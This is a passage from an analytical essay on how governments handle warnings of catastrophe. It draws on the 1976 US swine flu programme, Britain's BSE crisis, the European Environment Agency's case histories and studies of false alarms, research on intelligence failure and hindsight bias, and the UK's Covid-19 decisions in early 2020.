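Rather than vaccinate at once or do nothing, the government could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited for a second outbreak. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that if Sencer feared politicians would hesitate, he could have set an automatic trigger in advance, such as an outbreak of a given size. They conclude that producing the vaccine was reasonable but that "all-out action was a mistake" without clearer danger.

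The case for a stockpile depends on how fast the states could have used it. Leading sceptics in the states said afterwards that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. Nobody tested that, and two months might have been too slow for the first cities. Sencer still defended the decision in 2006, when he and Millar argued in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake.

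Sencer's defence is more convincing for March, when the government decided to make the vaccine, than for October, when it began injecting people. By October the Southern Hemisphere had been through a winter with no outbreak, and the chance of a pandemic had surely fallen. Yet the government had never said what evidence would change its plan, so Ford had no agreed point at which to stop. The original reasoning gave him no grounds to reconsider as long as his advisers told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability unknown. Making the vaccine was a sound decision with an unlucky result, but injecting it was a mistake that officials could have avoided with what they knew at the time, because Alexander had asked the right question before the programme began.

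### A new disease in cattle

In November 1986 pathologists at the British agriculture ministry's veterinary laboratory identified a disease that made cattle stagger and left their brains full of tiny holes. It was bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), which newspapers called mad cow disease. The likely cause is a prion, a misfolded protein that makes normal copies of the same protein misfold. Cattle caught the disease from feed containing meat and bone meal, which renderers made from the carcasses of other animals.

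A public inquiry later concluded that BSE probably began with a mutation in cattle, or possibly sheep, in the early 1970s, according to a government statement in Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament. If so, the disease circulated for over a decade before anyone noticed it.

By early 1988 officials were warning the agriculture minister that they could not rule out a danger to people. In March, sixteen months after the discovery of the disease, they consulted the chief medical officer, Donald Acheson. The government then asked Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to lead a small group of experts.

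Southwood's group reported in February 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health. Its members thought the disease was probably scrapie, a sheep disease, that had crossed into cattle. People had eaten sheep with scrapie for about two hundred years without apparent harm, so the group reasoned that they would probably be safe from BSE too. It added that the implications would be extremely serious if its assessment was wrong.

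The argument was reasonable, but it relied on BSE behaving like scrapie. In 1990 a pet cat died of a similar brain disease, though scrapie had never been known to infect cats. That should have weakened confidence in the comparison. The group had also expected no more than about 20,000 cases in cattle, but there were more than 180,000.

### What ministers did and what they said

The government's actions were more cautious than its words. In July 1988 it banned cattle and sheep feed made from the remains of these animals, and in August it began to slaughter cattle with symptoms and keep them out of the food supply. Southwood's group had suggested keeping certain offal out of baby food. In November 1989, more than six years before anyone identified a human case, ministers went further and banned brain, spinal cord and several other organs from all human food.

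Ministers publicly treated the question as settled. In May 1990, after the cat's death, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of cameras. Acheson announced that everyone could eat beef safely. In December 1995 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said there was "no conceivable risk" from beef. That same month the government banned using machines to strip the last meat from cattle backbones, because its advisers feared that pieces of spinal cord were getting into food. BBC News' *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000) reported that Dorrell later called his statement a mistake but maintained that the scientists had advised the government in good faith.

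Assurances that beef was safe weakened the precautions against BSE, because workers who had heard them for years had little reason to be thorough. Some mills made cattle feed on the same equipment as pig and poultry feed, which could still contain the material banned from cattle feed, and tens of thousands of cattle born after the ban developed BSE. In 1995 inspectors found that some carcasses had left slaughterhouses with pieces of spinal cord still attached.

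### The announcement of March 1996 and the Phillips Inquiry

On 20 March 1996 Dorrell told Parliament that doctors had found ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease, in unusually young patients. The government's advisers thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 offal ban. Within a week the European Union had banned exports of British beef, and the British government later slaughtered millions of older cattle.

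The next Labour government set up an inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, which published sixteen volumes in October 2000. It found that ministers had not lied. According to The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers*, they believed the risk was remote and were "preoccupied" with preventing alarm. The Inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and said its apparent purpose had been to "sedate" the public.

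Experts also feared causing alarm. The Inquiry found that advisory committees had repeatedly softened their risk assessments for this reason, and The Independent quotes its advice against doing so. Southwood's warning about what would follow if his group was wrong had largely been forgotten. Officials felt "in their heart of hearts" that "it would never happen", and they cited the report as if it had proved that beef was safe.

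That last finding makes it harder to say whether officials were dismissing the risk or reassuring the public. They spoke as if there was no risk and believed most of what they said, but they would have had no reason to ban the offal if they had believed it completely.

If the officials' advice of early 1988 counts as the first credible warning of a danger to people, the first binding measure to protect them followed within about six months, in August 1988. Officials did not acknowledge the danger until March 1996, almost eight years later.

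### Between 63 deaths and 136,000

After March 1996 nobody knew how many people would die of variant CJD, a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. Simon Cousens and colleagues, writing in Nature in 1997, thought the total could be as low as 75 or as high as 80,000. In 2000 Azra Ghani and colleagues, also in Nature, calculated that the deaths so far were consistent with a total anywhere from 63 deaths to 136,000. By the end of the epidemic, 178 people in Britain had died of the disease.

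The forecasts varied so widely because the incubation period was unknown. The first few dozen deaths could have been a large part of the total if people usually fell ill about ten years after infection, or the first of many thousands if they usually took forty years or more. Annual deaths then peaked at 28 in 2000 and began to fall, which would have been unlikely at the start of a huge epidemic. By 2003 Ghani's group expected about 40 more deaths, with an upper limit of 540.

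The number of deaths was near the bottom of both published ranges, so the modellers were not exactly wrong, but people who treated the upper limit as a prediction were. The low toll does little to vindicate the ministers who said that beef was safe. Variant CJD is always fatal, most of its victims were young, and the advisers blamed meat eaten before the offal ban. Roy Anderson and colleagues estimated in 1996 that more than 700,000 infected cattle had entered the food supply. Only 178 people died after exposure on that scale, mainly because BSE passes to humans with great difficulty, which nobody knew in 1989. The bans must also have prevented some deaths, though nobody can say how many.

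The count may not be final. A survey of stored appendix tissue, published in 2013, found abnormal prions in about one person in 2,000. Most of these people may never fall ill.

### What later officials learned

The errors were in opposite directions, but in both cases officials had kept their uncertainty from the public. Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of refusing to put a number on the chance of a pandemic. British ministers in effect told the public that mad cow disease posed zero risk to people. When he published his report, Phillips told the BBC that politicians "should make it plain to the public that they aren't certain".

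Sencer lost his job in February 1977, and his agency lost some of its reputation. Neustadt and Fineberg feared that people would accuse it of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new. That winter another strain of flu broke out in a Miami nursing home, and the only vaccine against it also contained the suspended swine flu vaccine. Califano still released it for people at high risk.

Before 1976 the American government had mostly reacted to new viruses after they appeared, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. In 1978 it produced a national plan. When a different swine flu began to spread in 2009, people immediately compared it with 1976. Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) described President Obama and his advisers as caught, like Ford and his advisers, between neglecting their duty and giving people a treatment they did not need.

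In 2009 officials ordered the vaccine first and decided separately whether to use it, as Neustadt and Fineberg had recommended. The pandemic was real but fairly mild, most of the vaccine arrived after the autumn peak, and only about a quarter of Americans took it. Gerwin (2012), in *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic*, found that although the government paid close attention to the lessons of 1976, its messages still did not match what the public believed about the vaccine's safety. The memory of 1976 did not stop officials from acting, but its effect on the public is harder to judge, because the late supply and mild disease also gave people reasons not to get vaccinated.

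In Britain, the main institutional result of BSE was the Food Standards Agency, which opened in 2000 to give advice independently of the agriculture ministry. Ministers had also become much readier to act on small risks. In December 1997 the government banned the sale of beef on the bone, although its advisers estimated only about a one in twenty chance that such meat would infect anyone in the following year. Many people ridiculed the ban, and ministers lifted it two years later. But ministers had published the odds, so the public could weigh the small reduction in risk against what they were being asked to give up.

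Other lessons did not last as long. In 2001 foot-and-mouth disease, which is highly contagious among livestock but almost harmless to people, broke out on British farms. Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, one of the Inquiry's three members, complained that the officials handling it had overlooked recommendations the Inquiry had published only months before. He told a science festival that the Inquiry's report was in danger of becoming a "£26m doorstop", the trade site Just Food reported.

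## What studies of many cases show about warnings, delay and false alarms

In 1976 American officials acted on a false warning, and over the next two decades British ministers played down a true one. To find out which mistake governments make more often, researchers would need records of how officials responded to many warnings, both true and false. They have collected many case histories, but mostly of true warnings.

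### A century of late lessons

The European Environment Agency has published 34 such histories in two volumes. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers fourteen hazards, including asbestos, X-rays, overfishing, CFCs and BSE. Its 2013 sequel, which has the same title, added more, including leaded petrol, tobacco smoke and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan.

The editors of the first volume looked for well-known hazards whose effects were understood well enough to judge how governments had dealt with them. They asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did about it, what the costs and benefits were, and what lessons followed. Most of the authors had taken part in the events. Joe Farman, who had found the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on CFCs, and two Greenpeace scientists co-wrote the one on tributyltin (TBT), a poison in ships'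 paint. The European Environment Agency was open about their involvement. They knew their subjects extremely well but were not neutral judges of them.

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust looked sharp and glass-like under a microscope and had injured people who breathed it. The British government decided to ban white asbestos a century later, in 1998. By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, and researchers expected it to cause 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in western Europe over the next 35 years.

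Britain's first binding measure, a 1931 regulation of the dust in asbestos factories, came 33 years after Deane's warning, so a hundred years overstates the delay before any action. Deane was also describing harm to factory workers' lungs. In its conclusions, the European Environment Agency treats mesothelioma, the cancer most closely associated with asbestos, as an unknown danger until 1959. Asbestos was therefore the subject of several warnings, each with its own delay, and a government could respond to one and neglect the next.

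In *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's project, David Gee, who started the project, describes the gap between warning and action as "decades-long" but gives no average. For example, governments took more than forty years to apply what scientists had learned about smoking and lung cancer. Public health scientists warned about leaded petrol in 1925, but the industry kept a near monopoly on research into it until the 1970s.

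Gee also gives three examples of fairly quick action, on DES (a drug given to pregnant women), vinyl chloride (used to make plastic) and DBCP (a pesticide). In each case, regulators acted soon after doctors or victims identified four to seven people with a very rare cancer or, for the pesticide, damaged sperm. The speed of the response may depend less on the size of the harm than on how easy it is to notice. A few cases of a rare disease are easy to notice and trace to a cause, while thousands of extra cases of a common disease can go unnoticed.

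### What the histories blame

Gee lists seven barriers to earlier action. Three mainly concern power: opposition from companies, short-term politics and finance, and a lack of public involvement in decisions. The other four concern knowledge. Complex systems are hard to understand, scientists want stronger proof than they can get in time for a decision, and officials estimate costs and benefits badly. Many people misunderstand the precautionary principle, the rule that governments should act against serious or irreversible threats before they have strong proof of harm.

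According to the preface to the first volume, a lack of political will seems to have mattered more than a lack of trusted information. The costs of prevention arrive soon and fall on people who know they will pay, while the costs of inaction come later and are spread widely. But the preface also says that misplaced certainty that there was no harm delayed prevention in most of the cases. Officials who are sure there is no harm have little reason to pay for research that might prove them wrong. Gee reports that the European Union devoted only about 3 per cent of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology to studying possible hazards.

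The level of proof that regulators require before acting determines who is harmed when they are wrong. Waiting for proof beyond reasonable doubt puts the risk of error on the people exposed to a hazard, while acting on reasonable grounds for concern may shift it to the makers and users of a harmless product. The European Environment Agency calls the choice of standard a political decision with ethical implications, and says it should depend on the possible harm, the benefits and the available alternatives.

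Most of these histories involve a company defending a profitable product, so their explanations don't cover every case of delay. For example, NASA missed its deadline for finding asteroids even though nobody profits from them.

A more basic problem with the evidence is that the first volume includes only hazards chosen after the harm had become clear, and describes every case as a missed warning. Its cases show that corporate opposition, scientific doubt and short-term thinking often accompany failure. But the same conditions may be just as common when governments act in time, or when the warning is false. Without those cases for comparison, nobody can tell which conditions cause the delay.

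Some of these histories can count as either failures or successes, depending on the question. Gee later counted five of the 34 as precautionary action, including the French ban on TBT in 1984 and the European bans on hormones and some antibiotics in farming. All three had appeared in the first volume as missed warnings. CFCs also appeared there as a missed warning, because the agency expected thousands of extra skin cancers from the damage already done. Yet governments limited CFCs before anyone had measured harm to people.

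### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The first volume's editors looked for false alarms by inviting industry representatives to submit examples. Some pointed to an American publication with about 25 "unfounded health scares". The editors asked for the strongest half dozen, but on closer examination those representatives did not think the cases were robust enough to use.

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which Hansen and Tickner wrote for the second volume, describes a systematic search for false alarms. It draws on an earlier article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which used the literature and interviews to compile 88 cases of regulation that somebody had called needless. Most of the cases came from a few books and reports by critics of regulation.

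Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm if regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk was absent. Bans, restrictions and warning labels counted as measures, but further research did not. They relied first on international scientific reviews, then on national ones, and on individual studies if there were no reviews. Their cases divide as follows.

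| Verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Ozone loss, global warming, acid rain |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones, BSE |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | See below |

One of the four false alarms was the swine flu programme of 1976. In another, American regulators required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism by which it caused cancer in rats did not apply to people.

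The third concerned southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected the previous year's disaster to recur. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because of the weather.

The fourth was food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects. American regulators allowed it for canned bacon in 1963, then withdrew permission in 1968 after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The regulators gave no new approvals until the 1980s. Reviews from 1981 onwards concluded that irradiated food was safe to eat.

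Hansen and Tickner think most of these decisions were reasonable when officials made them. They found the costs were mainly economic, apart from the deaths and injuries from the swine flu vaccine, and that alternatives limited the damage. For instance, people who could not buy irradiated meat could still cook ordinary meat properly. They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution.

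That conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. The 88 are cases that critics chose to complain about, so the list omits needless rules that nobody wrote about, and four out of 88 is not the rate at which regulators raise false alarms. The agency's missed warnings came from a separate selection, and comparing two hand-picked lists can't show which error is more common.

The rule of 67 per cent confidence also keeps the number of false alarms low. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out harmless, there would be up to 36 false alarms instead of four. Even when a risk was real, regulating it may not have been worth the cost. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They list monosodium glutamate, the flavour enhancer, as a real risk, although American food regulators regard it as generally safe.

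The chapter is most persuasive as a check on critics who say that history is full of false alarms. Books of supposed environmental myths included both ozone loss and global warming, and at least 28 of the 88 cases involved a real danger, so the critics need a better list of examples to support their claim.

The eleven unregulated alarms deserve more attention than the chapter gives them, because they include warnings that officials were right to dismiss, which historians seldom record. When a small study in 1998 suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, and large studies later found no link. But the same category includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women, so officials were not right to ignore every warning in it.

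### Signals, noise and hindsight

Scholars of military intelligence have a different explanation for missed warnings. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked how Japan had surprised the United States in December 1941 when American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic messages. She called a clue that points to a particular danger a *signal*, and the irrelevant or misleading clues around it *noise*. That September, Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships lay within Pearl Harbor. The purpose of that message was obvious after the attack but harder to see before it, because Japanese agents were also watching other ports and much of the evidence pointed to an attack in south-east Asia, which Japan also carried out. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had the relevant evidence but could not distinguish it from the noise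 until after the attack.

In the 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable*, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the worst failures usually came from how leaders used intelligence rather than how it was collected, and that every proposed cure had drawbacks. If analysts always assume the worst, governments waste money and may provoke the enemy, and leaders stop listening after a few false alarms. Israel mobilised in the spring of 1973 for an Egyptian attack that did not come, then mobilised too late for the one that came in October. Appointing an official devil's advocate soon becomes a formality. Betts thought reforms could reduce the number of failures but not eliminate them, and he recommended "tolerance for disaster".

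The agency's 2001 conclusions mention military intelligence as a field that has long taken precautions under uncertainty. Betts's account makes it a discouraging model, because the people who work in it have large budgets and a professional duty to expect attacks, and attacks still surprise them.

Hindsight makes these failures look more avoidable than they were. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had students read a short account of an obscure 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes, including a victory for either side. He did not tell one group the result, and he told each of the other four that a different outcome had occurred, so most of them received false information. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

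The first group gave a British victory about a 34 per cent chance, while students who believed that the British had won put it at about 57 per cent. The estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from about 21 per cent to 38 per cent among those who thought it had happened. The students also gave more weight to facts in the account that fitted the ending they had been given. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but their estimates were still inflated.

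That second result is a problem for anyone who studies early warnings. The editors of the first volume wanted their authors to judge officials by "the spirit of the times" and not with "the luxury of hindsight". Fischhoff's students had similar instructions and could not follow them. Historians should find this easier, because they know far more than students who have read one page, and they can check what people wrote at the time. But knowing the outcome can still lead them to date the first credible warning too early, which makes the delay look longer than it was.

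Noise and hindsight still do not explain all of the delay in the European histories. An enemy hides its preparations for an attack, and the evidence often arrives within days or weeks, whereas evidence about asbestos accumulated in public for decades. Wohlstetter's explanation fits the first years after a warning, when a sensible official might not be able to tell it from a dozen others. It fits what the agency calls "loud and late" warnings much less well, because the evidence was clear by then. The agency's own explanations, such as the cost of action and pressure from industry, are more plausible for those warnings.

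### When it pays to act on doubtful warnings

Suppose a government receives 100 warnings, 10 of them true, and officials believe 80 per cent of the true warnings and 20 per cent of the false ones. If they act on the warnings they believe, they will act on 8 true ones and 18 false ones, so later events will justify only about 31 per cent of their actions. The public will see officials who are wrong more than twice as often as they are right, even though their judgment is much better than chance.

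Those 18 wasted actions may still be worth it. If each preventive measure costs $10 million and always works, acting on 26 warnings costs $260 million. The table also includes losses from disasters the government fails to prevent.

| Policy | Spending on prevention | Total cost if a disaster costs $100 million | Total cost if a disaster costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every warning | $0 | $1,000 million | $10,000 million |
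| Act on the 26 that officials believe | $260 million | $460 million | $2,260 million |
| Act on all 100 | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |

The officials' 26 actions prevent 8 disasters, so acting on the warnings they believe saves money whenever a disaster would cost more than 3.25 times as much as the measure. If each disaster would cost $100 million, the officials save the country $540 million compared with doing nothing, despite the false alarms.

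For disasters that cost $1 billion each, relying on the officials' judgment costs more than acting on every warning. The officials are right about 72 of the 74 warnings they dismiss (97 per cent), but the two mistakes cost $2 billion. Acting on those 74 warnings as well would cost $740 million. When a disaster would cost more than 37 times as much as preventing it, the government saves money by acting even on warnings its officials do not believe.

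During a cholera outbreak in London in 1854, the physician John Snow blamed the water from a pump in Broad Street and recommended removing its handle. The authorities removed it the next day. Most doctors thought cholera spread through the air, and Robert Koch did not announce that he had identified the germ until thirty years later. The European Environment Agency points out that if Snow had been wrong, removing the handle would only have annoyed some residents. The outbreak was already declining, so the removal probably saved fewer lives than is often claimed, but Snow's recommendation was a good one on the evidence he had.

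The arithmetic leaves out several reasons to be cautious about acting. If measures work only half the time, the two thresholds double to 6.5 and 74. Some measures cause harm, as the 1976 vaccine did. False alarms can also make people ignore the next warning, which was Betts's concern, and nobody knows how much trust is lost with each false alarm.

The most serious objection is that nobody knows whether ten in a hundred warnings of a novel catastrophic risk are true. If only one in a hundred were true, about 4 per cent of the actions would be responses to true warnings, and a disaster would have to cost nearly 26 times as much as the measure to make acting on believed warnings worthwhile. A warning of a large enough disaster could also seem to justify any expense, however weak the evidence. No government could afford to act on every prediction of the end of the world, but it can often afford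 a measurement or a stockpile, which may improve the odds before it has to decide on anything larger.

### What officials gain from waiting

A government could understand all this and still neglect prevention, because the people who decide do not receive most of the benefit. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

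Their study concerns floods and storms, which voters know well, so the incentive to prepare for something that has never happened is probably weaker still. Voters may simply not notice preparedness, since successful prevention produces no dramatic pictures, so the study does not show that they oppose it. Either way, an official who fully believes a warning and thinks prevention could work still has an electoral reason not to act on it.

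Agencies also have reasons to avoid acknowledging a danger. Ozonoff and Boden, cited by Hansen and Tickner, argued in 1987 that once an agency admits a problem, the public expects it to act and may ask why it didn't act sooner. The remedy may conflict with other goals, such as economic growth, and the affected industry may accuse the agency of causing hysteria. On this account, an agency may keep denying a risk after it has stopped believing the denial, because the longer it waits, the more it will have to explain.

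Organisations can also miss a danger that nobody is trying to hide. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner drew on official accident inquiries to argue that disasters have an incubation period, in which small events accumulate unnoticed because they conflict with what people in the organisation believe. Staff may concentrate on a familiar problem and overlook a worse one, or dismiss complaints because they come from outsiders. At Aberfan in Wales, people had complained for years about the coal waste above the village before a heap of it slid onto the school in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. Turner chose cases that had ended in disaster, as the European agency mostly did, so his work can't show how many organisations with the same habits never have one.

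Officials may also keep quiet because they fear panic, a concern that appears in several earlier cases, from civil defence in the 1950s to BSE. Sociologists who interviewed survivors of fires, floods and explosions, including Enrico Quarantelli, found that panic was rare and that people usually helped one another. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued in *Elites and Panic* (2008) that officials' fear of public panic can lead them to withhold information or overreact. That research mostly concerns immediate emergencies. A minister who worries about panic may really be worried that shoppers will stop buying beef, which does happen and can be a sensible response to doubts about its safety. The best evidence that such fears hinder prevention still comes from individual inquiries, such as the one that found British advisers had softened their warnings about BSE.

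For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in government, international bodies, companies and campaign groups. Most doubted that existing arrangements could cope with a catastrophe. In late 2019 a senior expert who advised governments predicted that "something's going to happen" and that the world would take pandemics seriously only afterwards, as the United States had done with terrorism after September 2001.

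The interviewees blamed short-term incentives and a lack of time. One who had moved from government to a campaign group compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. Another suggested the term "tail end risk mitigation" because talk of global catastrophic risk scared senior leaders. The director of a non-governmental organisation worried that safety rules in one country might send businesses to another, a commercial form of the race argument.

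But few of them sounded resigned. Many thought that individuals could make a difference, and one described helping a congressional aide change a few words in a directive, which released a significant amount of money for ethics research. They were pessimistic about institutions but confident in small changes, so neither dismissal nor resignation describes their attitude very well. Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through existing contacts and further introductions, did not limit the study to people working directly on catastrophes, and did not claim that the results applied to policymakers in general.

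### The missing test of the stages

None of these studies adequately tests whether officials usually move from dismissing a risk to resigning themselves to it. The European agency recorded dates and actions but did not track officials' reasons over time. Healy and Malhotra measured votes, and Nathan and Hyams interviewed people only once, so neither study could show such a shift.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for examples of early action in its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020). To qualify, people had to have tackled a severe and complex problem decades ahead, without broad scientific concern, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether their efforts were working. After 10 to 20 hours of searching, the group had found no clear examples and six possible ones. This is weak evidence that nobody acts in time, because the search was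 brief and the conditions were very strict. Early action on CFCs would not qualify, because other scientists soon shared the concern and the first bans came within four years. The survey also did not examine what officials said, so it cannot show whether they went through the stages.

A proper test would start with warnings instead of disasters. Researchers could take every warning in, say, thirty years of reports from government science advisers and follow each one, whatever happened next. People who did not know the outcomes would then sort the official replies into "it isn't real", "we can't" and "we won't", which would limit the bias Fischhoff found. If the complaint is right, "we can't" should follow "it isn't real" much more often than it comes first or appears at the same time. Most of the warnings would still concern ordinary hazards, and there may have been too few novel catastrophic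 risks to show whether the complaint holds for them.

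## Covid-19 in 2020: from low risk to unavoidable spread in ten weeks

At the end of 2019, doctors in Wuhan, China, reported cases of pneumonia they could not explain. Scientists soon traced the illness to a coronavirus related to the one that causes SARS, which killed about 800 people in 2003. They published the new virus's genetic sequence on 10 January 2020, according to *Chapter 1* of the UK Government's technical report on the pandemic.

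On 23 March the British government ordered almost everyone to stay at home. In the ten weeks before that, officials had called the risk low, tried to contain the virus, said it would spread whatever they did, and then set out to stop it. Britain has an unusually full record of those weeks because a public inquiry under Heather Hallett, a retired judge, could compel ministers and advisers to hand over documents and testify.

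### From very low to moderate

On 17 January Neil Ferguson's group of epidemiologists at Imperial College London published a warning based on arithmetic that any competent reader could check. China had reported 41 cases, but three infected travellers had already turned up in Thailand and Japan. About 3,300 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served some 19 million people. If an infected person had about ten days to travel before diagnosis, roughly one case in 580 would appear abroad. Three cases abroad therefore implied about 1,700 in Wuhan. The estimate was very uncertain, but even its lower limit was ten times the official count.

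A deputy chief medical officer was also worried by then. At the inquiry, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, later defended the failure to act on those fears, according to openDemocracy's *Top scientists have argued lockdown should have been a week earlier*. Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, recalls telling government advisers on 28 January that cases in China seemed to be doubling every three or four days. He added that delays in confirming cases made it hard to be sure.

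Officials raised their rating of the risk to the British public from very low to low on 22 January, and to moderate on 30 January, the day the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency. The ratings may have fairly described anyone's chance of catching the virus that week, but they were a poor guide to the following month, because a hundred infections that double every four days become 6,400 in 24 days.

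The government's planning was much more alarming. Hallett's *Module 2 Report* found that all four UK governments knew the reasonable worst case, in which up to 80 per cent of the population, or more than 50 million people, would catch the virus.

### The lost month

In early February, COBR, the government's emergency committee, heard that officials still believed the virus could be contained within China. The next day Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, reportedly told Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's senior aide, that the virus would probably sweep the world.

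On 10 February the health secretary, Matt Hancock, declared the virus a serious and imminent threat to public health, which gave officials power to detain people who might be infected. The same day, his department told the public that the risk was still moderate.

Nobody knew how far the virus had spread in Britain, because people with symptoms could get a test only if they had come from a high-risk area or had met someone with a confirmed infection. On 11 February, SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, noted in its minutes that all eight people with confirmed infections had caught the virus abroad. Ferguson thought this uninformative, since almost nobody else could qualify for a test, and he feared it would encourage complacency.

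On 21 February he wrote to Whitty that the government should assume the virus was already spreading in Britain, and relax only if proper surveillance showed that it was not. He reminded Whitty of a lesson from the BSE inquiry, that governments should not treat a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. On 25 February Whitty told journalists that the virus might still be containable. According to openDemocracy, the inquiry heard that ministers did not commission a plan until that day. Ireland (2025) reports in *Government response to COVID-19 was ‘too little too late’, inquiry concludes* that Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister, did not chair a meeting of COBR until 2 March.

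Hallett called February "a lost month". That could be hindsight, but Ferguson's email shows that at least one adviser was making the argument at the time. Even if he had been wrong, it would have been useful for the government to expand testing and plan how it would impose and lift restrictions if needed, and it could have done both without closing any shops.

### The case for slowing the virus

On 3 March the government published an action plan with a "contain" phase, to be followed by a "delay" phase if containment failed. At the press conference Johnson said he had visited a hospital with coronavirus patients and shaken hands with everybody. The government launched a handwashing campaign the next day.

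On 5 March, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General of the WHO, criticised in one sentence both countries that had not taken the virus seriously enough and countries that had decided they could do nothing. He was therefore treating dismissal and resignation as alternatives rather than stages. He named no country, so it would be wrong to read the remark as a verdict on Britain. He had evidence that governments were wrong to give up, because new cases in China had fallen steeply since early February.

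Britain moved to the delay phase on 12 March. Johnson warned that many more families would lose loved ones before their time. Vallance said it was "not possible to stop everybody getting it" and not desirable either, because the population needed some immunity. The BBC reported that the inquiry found containment had already failed by then, and that Whitty had not wanted Britain to be the first country to abandon it.

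Vallance had said that Britain could not stop everyone from catching the virus and should not try, and there was a serious argument for the second claim. If Britain suppressed the virus completely, most people would remain susceptible, and a second wave might arrive in winter, when hospitals are busiest. SAGE agreed unanimously on 13 March that complete suppression would lead to a second peak. The prediction was largely right, but it did not follow that Britain should not suppress the virus, because people who avoided infection in April could benefit from the better treatment that arrived in June and the vaccine that arrived in December. Nobody could have promised a vaccine that soon, though, and some advisers expected to wait much longer.

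Whitty also warned that people might tire of restrictions if the government imposed them too early. This resembles the form of resignation in which officials blame the public for supposedly refusing to cooperate. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, cites the advice on "behavioural fatigue" as an example of poor accountability, because several behavioural science teams in and around government gave separate advice. Most people complied with the first lockdown for far longer than many officials had expected.

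The government's scientists underestimated how far the virus had spread and at first advised waiting, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. Ministers did not overrule them. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Coronavirus*, a 2021 report by two parliamentary committees, also treated the early approach as a deliberate policy that advisers had proposed and ministers had accepted, and called it fatalistic.

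### Four days in March

By 13 March it was clear that Britain had several times as many cases as officials had estimated, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. At the time, Ferguson's group was comparing two policies. Under mitigation, the government would slow the epidemic to spread out hospital admissions, but about as many people would eventually catch the virus. Under suppression, it would cut social contact until each infected person passed the virus to fewer than one other person on average, and the epidemic shrank.

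In their mitigation scenario, the modellers assumed that people over 70 could reduce their contacts by 75 per cent while the rest of society carried on as normal, which Ferguson thought optimistic. They still projected that hospital demand would exceed capacity many times over and that about 250,000 people would die in Great Britain. Ferguson testified that hospitals would have been overwhelmed even if the virus had killed only 0.3 per cent of those infected, about a third of the rate he had assumed.

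On 16 March SAGE began to recommend introducing much stricter measures quickly. Ferguson gives two reasons. Early figures from intensive care units suggested that the epidemic was much further along than anyone had estimated, and advisers accepted that mitigation would overwhelm the hospitals, which the government now considered unacceptable. The figures were new information, but whether overwhelmed hospitals were acceptable was a political judgment, which ministers could have made in February.

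Johnson asked people that day to avoid unnecessary contact. On 18 March he announced the closure of schools. The next day he said that Britain could "turn the tide within the next 12 weeks", but Hallett judges that this was never realistic. He closed pubs and restaurants on 20 March and announced the lockdown on 23 March, in a broadcast watched by 27 million people, according to the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*.

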